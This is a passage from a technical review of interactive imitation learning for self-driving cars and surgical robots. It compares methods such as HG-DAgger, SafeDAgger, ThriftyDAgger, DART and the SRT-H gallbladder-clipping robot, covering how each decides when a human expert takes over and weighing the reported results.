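action = g(x) π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) π_N(o)

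π_H is the person and π_N is the learner. The gate g(x) is 0 while the state x belongs to the *permitted set*, the states that the expert considers safe, and 1 otherwise. The person responds to the full state x, but the learner has only its observation o. DAgger tosses a coin at every step, whereas g stays at 1 until the person hands back control. Nobody has to define the permitted set in advance, because the expert judges each case as it comes.

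Kelly and colleagues call the disagreement between the networks *doubt*. For a car, each network proposes a steering angle and a speed. If v₁ is the variance of the angles and v₂ the variance of the speeds, then

d(o) = √(v₁² + v₂²)

If five networks propose the same speed but steering angles of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 degrees, the doubt is 2. If they agree on everything, it is 0.

The threshold τ is the average doubt over the last quarter of the logged takeovers, so with 40 takeovers it is the average of the last ten. Earlier takeovers are left out because they corrected policies less like the final one. Since τ is an average, some of the last takeovers normally happened when doubt was below τ. A program that called the expert only when doubt passed τ would have called too late for those, or not at all. Kelly and colleagues used τ to judge where the finished policy was risky, and left automatic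 switching to future work.

### The driving test

The test road had two lanes in one direction, with a stationary car about every 30 metres in a randomly chosen lane. The policy received the car's position, heading and speed, and its distances to the lane edges and to the next obstacle in each lane. Cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same policy, which Kelly and colleagues had trained on 10,000 of the expert's actions. Each method then added about 2,000 labels per round for five rounds, but HG-DAgger collected fewer in the last round because its policy seldom needed a takeover by then.

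The real-car tests used simulated obstacles and a separate safety driver. The expert had an extra steering wheel and pedals. They turned the wheel to take control from the policy and pressed a button to give it back.

In about a kilometre of driving, the HG-DAgger policy never crashed or left the road, while the DAgger policy did each once. Its steering was also 21 percent closer to the human driver's than DAgger's was, by a measure of how much two distributions overlap. But with no failures in one kilometre, the true rate could still be as high as three per kilometre, so this result doesn't show that HG-DAgger fails less often than DAgger. Kelly and colleagues treat it only as a reason for further testing. In simulation, where they could test more, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than both alternatives.

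They also tested the doubt threshold, τ, in simulation by starting the finished policy from states on either side of it. The policy had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre when it started from states with doubt below τ, and 7.5 collisions and 12.1 departures per kilometre when it started from states above τ. Doubt therefore distinguished risky states from safe ones, even though all the starting states were similar in position, heading and speed.

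The method's main limit, given in a footnote, is that it does not suit domains where "the human expert cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations". The simulated cars in the doubt test started at about 10 miles an hour, so a car would travel 4.5 metres if the driver took a second to react. At 30 miles an hour, it would travel 13 metres. A surgical arm can close its jaws on a duct before the surgeon sees that it is the wrong one.

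### Predicted disagreement

The person in HG-DAgger has to watch every run continuously. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, had already proposed SafeDAgger, which uses a second network instead. This *safety policy* predicts, without asking the expert, whether the learner's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. The learner drives unless the safety policy predicts such a difference. The expert then drives, and only the states where this happens go into the training data.

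To train the safety policy, Zhang and Cho compared the learner with recordings of the expert. They marked a state as unsafe if the learner's steering differed from the expert's by more than 2.5 percent of the steering range (a squared difference above 0.0025, where full left is −1 and full right is 1). About a fifth of the first training examples were unsafe by this rule. In sample images, the safety policy mostly flagged other cars and sharp curves.

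SafeDAgger was tested in a racing simulator with 40 other cars on each training track. The expert was a program that could read the other cars' positions from the simulator. A policy trained only by cloning drove perfectly on the test tracks when the safety policy could hand control to the expert, which drove 7 percent of the time without traffic and 11 percent with it. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy drove perfectly by itself.

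DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of training examples (30,000 in each of the first two rounds and 10,000 in the third), drawn at random from up to 390,000 states per round. The comparison shows that training on states where disagreement was predicted helps more than training on random ones. It doesn't show how much of a person's time the method would save, because the expert was a program that could take over instantly and as often as required, whereas a human driver needs warning. Zhang and Cho therefore did one extra run in which the safety policy predicted disagreement a second ahead, and saw a similar trend.

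### Doubt and the cost of switching

A network that predicts disagreement can itself be wrong in unfamiliar states. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) therefore adds a limit on doubt, measured by the variance across the learner's ensemble. The learner may act only if this variance is low and its average action is close to the expert's. In an unfamiliar state, the average may match the expert's action by luck, but the limit on doubt still prevents the learner from acting. Ideally, the permitted difference from the expert would shrink as doubt grew, and the two fixed limits are a simple approximation to that.

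The rule makes training runs safer, but on its own it doesn't reduce how often the expert must answer, because it needs the expert's action for comparison at every step. Later authors often use the doubt condition alone to trigger requests for help. Kelly and colleagues point out that EnsembleDAgger came with no method for choosing the doubt limit, so they learned theirs from takeovers.

SafeDAgger can pass control back and forth between the person and the robot many times a second, because its simulator ran at 30 steps a second and its rule doesn't limit switching. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) aims to reduce switching, since each switch interrupts the person's other work and takes time. It makes interventions longer and rarer by making control harder to return to the robot than to take away, much as a thermostat turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off only at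 20. On three simulated tasks, LazyDAgger needed 60 percent fewer switches than SafeDAgger on average. With a real robot handling fabric, it again needed 60 percent fewer, and the trained policy had a 60 percent higher success rate.

### Novelty and risk on a budget

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, objected to both disagreement and doubt as triggers. A large difference from the expert's action is harmless when a gripper is moving through empty space, while a small one can ruin a grasp. And a state can be familiar but still hard, such as the moment when a ring has to pass over the end of a peg. ThriftyDAgger calls the person if either of two numbers is too high:

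- *Novelty* is the variance of the ensemble's actions, averaged over the parts of the action.
- *Risk* is 1 − Q(s, a), where Q is a learned estimate of the probability that the robot will finish the task from state s after action a. The estimate gives less weight to success that comes later.

The user chooses how often the robot may ask for help, for example at 1 percent of steps. The program then sets each limit so that 99 percent of previously visited states fall below it. The robot regains control when its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median.

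Hoque and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a ring and threads it over a peg. Each method started from 30 demonstrations. The first two columns of numbers are averages per successful training run.

| Method | Interventions | Person's actions | Success alone, of 100 | Success with help, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | – | – | 24 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 | 17 |
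| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 | 11 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 | 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 | 20 |

When either the novelty test or the risk test was removed, ThriftyDAgger's success rate without human help fell to 49 percent, so both tests contributed. But ThriftyDAgger received more than twice as many human actions per run as HG-DAgger, and some of its 16-point gain over HG-DAgger may come from having more of them to learn from.

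The budget limits how often the robot calls the person, but not how long the person stays. With a budget of 1 percent, the person controlled the robot for 42 percent of the steps in successful training runs.

Whether that is a good bargain depends on how much time a switch costs. Hoque and colleagues define the person's burden as

B = C(L + I)

where C is the number of interventions, I is the number of actions in each, and L is the time lost in switching to the person and back, measured in steps. From the table, the burden per run is 0.88L + 43.6 for ThriftyDAgger and 1.46L + 13.2 for LazyDAgger. ThriftyDAgger is therefore the lighter of the two only if L is more than about 52 steps. For a robot that makes 5 decisions a second, that is just over ten seconds.

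### One person and three robots

Ten people then supervised three simulated robots at once, all doing the ring task. Whenever no robot needed help, the supervisors played a card game of finding matching pairs, which stood in for other work that requires concentration. With HG-DAgger, they skipped the game and watched all three robots. Each session lasted 350 steps.

| Method | Interventions | Person's actions | Robots' successes | Card pairs found | Idle steps per robot |
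|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 26 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots had 80 percent more successes and the participants found 58 percent more card pairs than with LazyDAgger, the next best method that let people do other work. The participants also found ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger less frustrating than the other two methods. Hoque and colleagues suspect that watching three robots was too hard with HG-DAgger, and that SafeDAgger interrupted people too often.

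Even so, people using ThriftyDAgger were operating a robot for 179 of the 350 steps, or about half the time. At that rate, six robots would take up almost all of a person's time, even if switching took none. Waymo's remote agents each cover far more cars, but they give advice and don't drive.

In the same paper, a da Vinci surgical robot had to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs. The policy received small colour images and chose movements in two dimensions. Training began with 25 demonstrations and continued for 1,500 steps. Without help, the cloned policy failed in all 15 attempts, while the HG-DAgger policy succeeded in 10 and the ThriftyDAgger policy in 12. With a person available to help, both interactive methods succeeded in all 15 and needed an average of 0.4 interventions per run.

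A difference of two successes in 15 could easily be chance, so automatic requests seem to have done about as well as a person who watched the whole time, with a similar number of human actions (15.2 per training run versus 13.9). The task was also more forgiving than cutting a duct, since an operator can lift a badly placed cable and lay it again.

### Triggers that change as the learner improves

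A fixed uncertainty threshold can keep triggering requests for help in situations the learner has already mastered. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, trained a network to imitate the expert's decision to step in. At each labeled state, the network learns to score the expert's action −1, and to score the learner's action +1 if it differs too much from the expert's. As the learner improves, fewer of its actions score +1 and requests become rarer. Training also passes scores back to earlier steps, so that a request can come before the mistake. When scores were not passed back, the final policy's success rate in a driving simulator fell from 82 to 57 percent.

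With the expert's involvement limited to 2,000 steps, the new method reached 82 percent success, compared with 58 percent for ThriftyDAgger, 61 percent for HG-DAgger and 84 percent for the expert itself. The new method and ThriftyDAgger both used about 2,000 labels, so the advantage came from asking at more useful moments. On a simpler navigation task, the new method reached 63 percent success with 400 labels, while ThriftyDAgger reached 42 percent with 2,000. The experts were neural networks, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real people may make mistakes that these experts don't.

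Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, wait until a run is over and then ask the expert only about states unlike those already labelled. A state qualifies if its distance to the fifth-nearest labelled state is above a limit. They set the limit by *conformal prediction*, which uses the ranking of past scores to control how often future scores will exceed a limit. In their main tests, about 93 to 95 percent of the states the first policy visited were above the limit. The expert therefore labels almost every state at first, and fewer as the labelled states fill the space.

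This method needed 97 percent fewer queries than DAgger to balance a double pendulum, 72 percent fewer to push an object with an arm and 63 percent fewer to make a one-legged robot hop. On the hopping task, it needed a third more queries than ThriftyDAgger. The statistical guarantee strictly applies only if later states follow the same pattern as those used to set the limit. This no longer holds once the policy changes, so Firouzkouhi and colleagues treat the guarantee as an ideal.

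The experts were again programs. A human expert would have to label the recordings without controlling the machine, which can cause errors. The distances were also between lists of 9 to 23 numbers describing the robot and its surroundings. A useful distance between endoscope images would be harder to define, since two views that look alike can show different tubes.

### Requests triggered by force

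In *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control*, the policy of a robot that fits parts together predicts contact forces as well as movements, and a detector compares the predicted forces with the measured ones 50 times a second. If the total difference is too large, the robot pauses and goes slack so that a person can guide it by hand. After 50 corrections per task, the average success rate on five plug-insertion tasks was 77.2 percent, compared with 40.0 percent for the best alternative and 31.6 percent for HG-DAgger. The method also blends corrections into the robot's path in a new way, so the improvement can't be attributed to the force trigger alone.

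In the detector's own test, the researchers set the limit for each task so that every detector caught every failure. At those limits, 98.8 percent of the force-based detector's alarms were correct, compared with 73 to 76 percent for three alternatives that did not use force.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how often the robot fails. The policy with force input failed in about two thirds of its trials, so an alarm that went off in every trial would have been correct about two thirds of the time. If the test runs failed at that rate, the force detector gave a false alarm in roughly 2.5 percent of successful runs. For a policy that failed only once in 100 runs, the same detector would give about 2.5 false alarms for every real failure, and fewer than 30 percent of its alarms would be correct.

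The researchers didn't measure how much of the person's time the detector saved. It would also be of limited use in surgery, because it can react only after the instrument has touched something. That may be early enough when a plug has missed its socket but too late when the instrument has touched a thin blood vessel.

### An assistant that does most of the work

*Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the human supervisor but gives most of the operating to a program, called the *assistant expert*. A person demonstrates the task once. The program then finds the same object in new camera images, works out how it has moved and turned, and adjusts the demonstrated path to match. It records the remaining demonstrations this way. During later training, it takes over from the learner at random, for several actions at a time, and whenever the gripper is close to the object. The person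 steps in only when the task is about to fail.

On two simulated and two real tasks, such as hanging a cup on a holder, the person performed nine to ten times fewer actions than with HG-DAgger and two similar methods. Average success rates were within 4 percentage points of those of the other methods. The ten participants in simulation and five with the real robot also rated their workload about half as high as with the other methods. For the cup task, the workload score fell from 62.5 to 28.8 out of 100.

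The learner can also become better than its assistant. With 30 training runs, it put a ball through a hoop in 90 percent of attempts, slightly below the assistant's 92 percent, and with 80 runs it reached 98 percent. The assistant works by shifting one demonstrated path, which it can do because a cup keeps its shape when it moves. A gallbladder stretches and folds when an instrument pulls on it, so this method would probably work much less well on a gallbladder.

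### Whether a learner can detect its own errors

Robot-gated methods depend on a warning signal that rises before the learner makes a serious mistake. There is some evidence that such signals exist. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, doubt separated safe from risky starting states, and ThriftyDAgger's requests led to success in all 20 assisted runs of the ring task. But 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14 percent. In the same ring test, the LazyDAgger policy failed in 9 of 20 runs even though a person was available to help. People using HG-DAgger rescued every run, so rescue was possible in this task. LazyDAgger's signal came too late, ended the help too soon or didn't come at all.

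Cai and colleagues give two examples from simulated driving in which disagreement among the learner's networks is a misleading measure of doubt. In one, the car in front suddenly turns right and the learner needs help, but its networks agree, so it doesn't ask. In the other, the learner takes a curve correctly, but its networks disagree, so the program calls the expert unnecessarily. Firouzkouhi and colleagues explain that one source of such false alarms is that networks can disagree when a state has several good actions. If a car can pass an obstacle on either side, some networks may choose left and others right, however much data they have.

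Agreement is also weak evidence when all the networks depend on the same faulty information. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) shifted the reading of one joint sensor on a simulated four-legged robot, and every ensemble tested lost the ability to walk. They then let each ensemble retrain itself while in use, with its own combined action as the label. Ensembles whose networks each received a random part of the sensor readings recovered almost completely over 100 runs, but an ensemble whose networks all received every reading did not. The experiment tested recovery, not requests for help, but it suggests that networks with identical inputs can all be wrong at the same time.

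A robot may fail to ask for help with the errors that a surgeon or driver would most want to catch. Surgical demonstrations contain very few near misses, so every network may mistake a wrong tube for the right one if they look alike, and the robot's measured doubt would stay low as the jaws closed. A risk estimate might not help either, because it has to be learned from failures. On the road, a closed ramp with a missing barrier could look like any open ramp. SafeDAgger has an additional weakness in such cases, because its safety policy receives only the features that the learner's network extracts from the image and can't use any detail that the network leaves out.

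### Fewer labels and less watching

A person who must be ready to take over is occupied even when they aren't giving labels. In the driving experiments of Cai and colleagues, HG-DAgger used 900 labels, but the expert had to watch all 2,000 steps. Another human-gated method used 400 labels and also required 2,000 steps of watching. With Cai and colleagues' robot-gated method, the learner and expert together drove for 7,700 steps, and the researchers counted only about 2,000 of these as the expert's time.

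That count is fair only if the expert can do something else during the other 5,700 steps. On a public road in California, the test driver must be able to take control at any time. If the expert is also the test driver, all 7,700 steps take up their time, nearly four times as many as with HG-DAgger. The better policy might still justify the extra time.

Automatic requests free the person only if the machine can wait safely for an answer. In the three-robot study, each robot using ThriftyDAgger stood idle for an average of 26 of the 350 steps, which does no harm when the robot is only holding a ring. A robotaxi can also wait if it has stopped at the kerb, but not while it is travelling at 30 miles an hour. A surgical arm aiming a clip applier can usually pause, though not for long if a vessel is bleeding.

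The wait also depends on where the expert is. If a surgeon needs five minutes to come from another room, the wait L is 1,500 steps at 5 decisions a second, and the surgeon spends almost all of the time for one request getting there. A surgeon who stays in the room answers sooner but isn't free for other patients. The assistant expert of Zhang and colleagues doesn't free the human expert, who still watches every run in case the task is about to fail.

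Firouzkouhi and colleagues propose that the expert label a run after it ends. This removes the wait for an answer, but it also means the expert can't stop a run that goes wrong. That is acceptable for a simulated pendulum, but a car or a surgical arm would still need someone or something else to step in.

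## Recovery examples and recordings gathered in advance

An expert can show a robot how to recover from mistakes without the robot ever taking the controls. Engineers can deliberately put the machine in a bad position, disturb it while an expert operates it, alter existing recordings, or record enough ordinary expert work to capture the corrections experts make anyway. These methods avoid exposing patients and cyclists to an unfinished policy. But they cover the learner's mistakes only if someone anticipates them or random disturbances happen to produce similar situations, whereas DAgger finds the mistakes by letting the learner make them.

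### Failures staged on purpose

ImitateCholec, a surgical dataset by Hansen and colleagues, divides the clipping and cutting stage of a gallbladder removal into 17 tasks. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, places three clips on the left tube (usually the cystic duct) and cuts it, then does the same on the right tube (usually the cystic artery). After each clip or cut, the arm returns to a home position so that a person can load a clip or change the instrument. The dataset contains more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, an average of about 31 per task on each organ.

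An operator cannot permanently clip and cut the same duct 31 times, so the researchers avoided doing either until the last repetition. They disabled the latch on the clips so that the jaws could close on the duct and open again. For the cuts, the operator placed the scissors around the tube without closing them fully, and the researchers later edited the recordings so that the jaw angle continued to fully closed, as if the scissors had cut. The dataset therefore contains at most 68 real cuts, two per organ. In the other cutting demonstrations, a computer generated the label for the final closing of the scissors, and the images never show the tissue being cut.

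The two trained assistants who served as experts also recorded recoveries from misplaced instruments for the grasp, the six clips and the two cuts. The same technique with the clips lets an operator easily stage dangerous near misses without harming the organ. For example, the operator can close the jaws around both tubes at once, open them, back away and approach the right one.

Kim and colleagues used this data to train SRT-H, which consists of two policies. The *high-level policy* chooses an instruction in words, and the *low-level policy* turns it into arm movements. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a news summary of the work, the high-level policy receives the last five endoscope images every three seconds. It then produces both the next task and a corrective instruction, such as "move the right gripper away from me", along with a flag for whether a correction is necessary.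 The low-level policy receives the corrective instruction if the flag is on, and the task otherwise. In training, the flag was on for the staged recovery recordings and off for the ordinary ones, which is how the robot learned when to correct.

The robot completed all 17 tasks on each of eight organs that were new to it. In one video, the clip applier heads for both tubes, and the high-level policy redirects it to one. In others, the policy corrects an overshoot and a missed grasp. The robot also performed well when researchers added red dye to imitate blood, although the training data had no such examples. People still loaded the clips and changed the instruments.

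Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31 percent. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* also reports that the robot was nearly 41 percent slower than an expert surgeon. The robot's high-level policy set the flag correctly 95 percent of the time but chose the right correction, out of 18, only 70 percent of the time. The robot could still succeed because most corrections are small and reversible, and the policy chooses again three seconds later. If the errors were independent, three wrong corrections in a row would happen about 3 percent of the time, which is tolerable when an instrument is in open space but not when scissors are already closing.

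Staging covers only the failures that someone thought of and could set up safely. A misplaced instrument is easier to stage than a torn artery. A staged failure also starts from rest, whereas a learner usually arrives at a bad position while moving. Hansen and colleagues left out about 10 percent of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched. They also dissected every organ until the duct and artery were clearly visible before recording. These choices made the data cleaner but removed the cases in which a robot, like a surgeon, is most likely to confuse the two.

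### DAgger with words as labels

In addition to staged failures, SRT-H's training included a phase in which a person watched the robot and corrected it in speech. The robot learns from corrections such as "move the left arm a bit to the left", according to The Robot Report. Kim and colleagues call this phase high-level DAgger because the labels are instructions for the high-level policy instead of movements.

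This makes the labels much easier to give. Saying "left" takes about a second, compared with perhaps 10 for labelling a full surgical movement. The person also doesn't have to predict how far the arm will travel, because the low-level policy determines that. However, the low-level policy must already be able to carry out the instruction, so telling the robot to press on a bleeding vessel won't help if no recording shows how to do it.

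The stage also requires an unfinished policy to run on tissue with a person watching, which is acceptable for pig organs outside the body. Kim and colleagues tested versions of the robot that lacked this stage, the corrective instructions, the wrist cameras or the division into two policies. They compared success, speed and recovery from errors, and concluded that the two-level design improved recovery. The eight successes came from the complete system, which had both staged recoveries and spoken corrections, so they are not evidence that staged recoveries alone are enough.

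### Disturbing the expert

An alternative to imagining failures is to produce them at random. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, added noise to the expert's commands during the demonstration. If π*(x) is the expert's command in state x, the robot executes

π*(x) + noise, with noise drawn from N(0, Σ)

N(0, Σ) is a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, and the matrix Σ sets how large the noise is in each part of the action and which parts vary together. Suppose a driver steers 2 degrees left and the noise adds 1 degree to the right. The car turns only 1 degree left and drifts, so the driver steers back. The label is always the driver's own command, so the data show a competent driver correcting errors caused by the noise.

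The noise should resemble the mistakes of the finished policy, which does not exist yet. DART therefore estimates it in rounds:

1. Record some demonstrations, and train a policy π̂ on them.
2. Compare the policy's actions with the expert's in the recorded states.
3. Set the noise from the differences, and scale it up or down.
4. Record more demonstrations with this noise, add them to the earlier ones and retrain.

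Steps 2 and 3 use two formulas:

Σ̂ = average of (π̂(x) − π*(x))(π̂(x) − π*(x))ᵀ

Σ = α Σ̂ / (T tr Σ̂)

T is the number of steps in a run, and tr Σ̂ is the sum of the variances. α is a guess at the total squared error that the finished policy will make in one run. Suppose the trained policy typically misses the driver's steering angle by 1 degree but always matches the driver's speed. The noise then affects only the steering. If the user expects the squared error in operation to be three times that on the recordings, the steering noise has a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.7 degrees.

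The supporting theory is weak. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the learner's runs differ from the noisy demonstrations, and let the error at each step be at most 1. Laskey and colleagues proved that, over a run of T steps, the learner's total error on its own runs differs from its error on the demonstrations by at most T√(D/2). Neither total can exceed T, so the bound is informative only if D is below 2 for the whole run. They also proved that adding noise makes D smaller, but without noise D is infinite as soon as the learner departs from a deterministic expert, so any finite value is an improvement.

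The experiments are more convincing. In simulation, with a trained network as the expert, DART matched DAgger on four walking and running tasks. During data collection on the hardest task, a humanoid with 17 controls, DART's noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5 percent, while the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80 percent less than the expert. Unfitted noise, equal in all directions, worked badly.

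Four people then taught a Toyota robot to push food packages aside in a cupboard until it could reach a mustard bottle. Each person gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more for each method. The policies trained without noise succeeded in 49 percent of tests, and the DART policies in 79 percent. With twice as much noise variance, the DART policies succeeded in 72 percent. Laskey and colleagues suggest that this much noise may have been too much for the people to handle. The theory assumes that the noise does not change how the expert behaves, and Kelly and colleagues' worries about perceived lag apply here too. The test with people didn't include DAgger, so it shows an advantage only over cloning.

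Random noise produces some failures much more easily than others. If each step pushes an instrument 1 millimetre left or right at random, the pushes partly cancel out, and after 100 uncorrected steps the instrument is typically about 10 millimetres off. A policy that errs by 1 millimetre to the same side every time would be 100 millimetres off. Independent noise therefore reproduces the errors of an inconsistent policy better than those of a biased one, and an expert's continual corrections narrow the range of errors further.

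The noise also has to be safe even at its largest. A 2-millimetre jolt is harmless in open space, but with live scissors around a duct it may cause the injury that the training is meant to prevent. Researchers would have to reduce the noise near tissue, where recovery examples matter most, or use blunted instruments and clips that don't latch. Steering noise on a public road poses the same problem when a cyclist is alongside.

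### Recoveries computed from old recordings

Software can also alter recorded data so that the robot appears off course, without disturbing anyone. Laskey and colleagues recall that Pomerleau's early self-driving car steered towards the edge of the road and could not get back. Bojarski and colleagues later solved this for lane keeping by shifting and rotating camera images and computing the steering to match. In 2018, Waymo's ChauffeurNet did the same with whole paths, moving the car off its recorded course at one point and fitting a smooth path back.

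*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* adds DART's noise to this approach. The expert takes over from the learner as usual and gives clean corrections. A program then displaces states near those corrections and computes a smooth return to the recorded path, staying within the range of speeds and accelerations in the demonstrations.

The size of the displacement comes from the policy itself, which is a diffusion model. The program takes an action of the expert, adds some noise to it and lets the policy remove the noise. With little noise, the result stays close to the expert's action, and with more it moves towards what the policy would have done alone. In a simulator, the program repeats this for 13 amounts of noise and measures how far the robot settles from the recorded path. It fits the curve

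x = Ws / (s + k(1 − s))

where x is the distance from the path, s is the policy's share of control, and k is how strongly the expert pulls back compared with the policy. W is the distance at which the policy would settle with full control. If k = 4 and each has half the control, x is one fifth of W. The program can thus estimate W without letting a poor policy run freely, which matters because such a policy soon wanders so far that its distance from the path means little.

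On a simulated arm with three links, cloning succeeded in 68.0 percent of attempts. After five rounds of takeovers, HG-DAgger reached 87.3 percent and the calibrated method 89.3 percent. Across all rounds, the calibrated method was 2.8 points better on average. It did about as well as the best fixed noise level, which the researchers could find only by trying several. The best level fell as the policy improved, from 8–16 units in the first round to 2–4 by the fourth, so noise that helps early in training can hurt later.

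In a second, photorealistic simulation, the calibrated method reached 63.4 percent after two rounds, compared with 58.1 percent for HG-DAgger, but the margins of error overlapped. The displaced states in this simulation kept their original camera images, so the policy received images showing the arm in one place and joint readings that put it in another. Both experiments used a path-planning program as the expert.

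A simpler method needs neither takeovers nor a simulator. Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, trained planners that predict the next 20 movements of an arm at once. Suppose a joint turns from 30 to 50 degrees in 20 steps in a recording, and the training program changes the starting angle to 33 degrees. Ordinary noise training keeps the original movements as labels, so the joint would still turn 20 degrees and end at 53. Park and Lee instead require only the last ten steps to match the recorded angles. The first ten steps from the displaced start have no labels, so the network can learn its own path back.

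They tested this on 51 simulated tasks with six types of policy and 100 demonstrations per task. Average success rose by 7 to 12 points for every type, while training with ordinary noise changed it by −3 to +3 points. From states where unmodified policies had gone off course, the predicted paths of four types now ended closer to the demonstrations than they began. The paths of the two diffusion-based types still moved away from the demonstrations, but less than before.

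The size of the gain is less certain, because Park and Lee report each task's result at its best setting, measured over 50 attempts. If a task's true success rate were 58 percent, the best of four equally good settings would score, on average, about 7 points too high by luck. This error is smaller for very easy or very hard tasks. The planners also received exact positions instead of camera images, and the experiments used no real robot.

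A method can also use the recordings unchanged. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives more weight to recorded states in which the policy does badly, while limiting the weights to patterns that some policy could produce. This helps when, for example, cameras have recorded one part of a building more often than another, but it creates no new examples of recovery. In Park and Lee's comparison, it raised the success rate of policies that predict one action at a time only from 0.5 to 1.6 percent.

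Altered recordings suit failures where the robot is in the wrong place and a computer can calculate the way back. When a car is out of position on an empty road, a computer can use geometry to produce both the new camera image and the correct steering. Shifting a surgical instrument beside a duct in the data would also require redrawing the tissue it had hidden or pushed aside. If the displaced instrument has already torn something, the smooth path back to the demonstration is the wrong training label.

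### Recording surgeons at work

Ordinary operations involve real tissue, bleeding and the small corrections that surgeons make without thinking. Surgeons still do most keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments, so most of the movement data are lost and only the video remains. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) put sensors on such instruments and trained a robot to remove a live rabbit's appendix without using the robot to collect any demonstrations.

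A keyhole instrument enters the body through a *trocar*, a short tube in the abdominal wall. The trocar stops the shaft from moving sideways at that point, so the instrument can only tilt in two directions, roll, slide in and out, and open or close its jaws. A small unit outside the body measured tilt and roll with a motion sensor, depth with a light beam aimed at the trocar, and jaw opening with a magnet on the handle. It also recorded when the surgeon pressed the pedal for electrosurgery, which cuts and seals tissue with electric current.

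Sensor timing mattered a great deal. In the first version, the depth reading lagged the angle readings by 325 milliseconds, which is more than three decisions for a policy that makes ten a second. Correcting each sensor for its own delay cut the depth error from 2.69 to 1.36 millimetres. The researchers also withheld the jaw opening from the policy, because with it the policy learned that closed jaws should keep closing, the same mistake Spencer and colleagues' braking car had made at the yellow light.

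The team first chose a design using 533 demonstrations on two dead rabbits. They then recorded a surgeon operating on four live rabbits in a single session. After they removed faulty recordings, 849 demonstrations remained, about 210 per animal and 135 minutes in all. They could record this many because the surgeon rehearsed the cut repeatedly with the pedal pressed but no current. The surgeon divided the appendix only once in each animal, so the 849 demonstrations include at most four real cuts.

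The robot then operated on four other live rabbits. Each time, the surgeon positioned the instruments, handed over control and stood ready to take it back. The surgeon also pressed a key to tell the policy which phase the operation was in: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut or cutting.

| Rabbit | Completed | Policy in control | Current on | Largest shift at the trocar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
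| 1 | Yes | 34.2 s | 4.6 s | 0.20 mm |
| 2 | Yes | 16.8 s | 3.0 s | 0.21 mm |
| 3 | Yes | 14.7 s | 3.2 s | 0.84 mm |
| 4 | No | – | – | – |

In the fourth rabbit, the left arm started too close to its joint limits, so the controller stopped it before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation. The cutting jaws were closed whenever the policy had the current on, and the shift at the trocar stayed far below the 5 millimetres at which the robot would have stopped.

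This is strong evidence that recordings from a surgeon's own instruments can be good enough to train a robot for live tissue. We can conclude little about reliability, though, because the policy was in control for a total of only 66 seconds, and its success in all three animals is compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 percent.

The robot also relied on the surgeon's key presses to identify the current phase. The team had trained a network to recognize the phase from the video, but during the live operations it agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6 percent of steps, about as often as a random choice among four phases would. In simulation, replacing the correct phase with a network's guess cut the share of successful approaches from 81 to 25 percent. So the surgeon was answering a simple query throughout the operation. SRT-H made the equivalent choice by itself, but it was tested on organs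 that did not bleed or move with breathing.

Recording captures experts' failures in the proportions in which they occur. Hansen and colleagues put the number of US gallbladder removals at more than 750,000 a year. If hospitals recorded 1 percent of them and a certain mishap occurred once in 300 operations, they would collect 25 examples a year. That is slow, but no one has to imagine the mishap or cause it. Recording doesn't help with mistakes that only a robot makes, such as reaching for the wrong side of a thread because a blue drape is missing.

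### Movements estimated from video

Surgical video is far more plentiful than sensor recordings, but it doesn't include numerical measurements of the surgeon's movements. The makers of surgical robots, whose machines measure every movement, often restrict access to that data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SurgVIL*, estimated the movements from the video. A program draws a three-dimensional model of the instrument, compares the drawing with the video frame, and adjusts the model's position and angle until the two match. It also penalizes sudden jumps between frames.

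The estimates are rough, with average errors of 6.3 millimetres and 4 degrees for a needle driver and 9.5 millimetres and 7 degrees for curved scissors. Yee and colleagues chose sensors for this reason, noting that a depth error of 2.7 millimetres was enough to ruin the lift in their simulator. But the two errors are not quite comparable. Chen and colleagues' labels are movements from one frame to the next, so they are still right if the program always places the scissors 9 millimetres too deep. Yee and colleagues' error came from a delay, which distorted the movements themselves.

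Chen and colleagues also used other data alongside these labels. For each task, half of the training examples came from artificial tissue, where the robot recorded its movements exactly, and the video examples counted half as much in training. They trained three types of policy with and without video and tested each policy 20 times in every setting. The table shows the average change in success rate after adding video.

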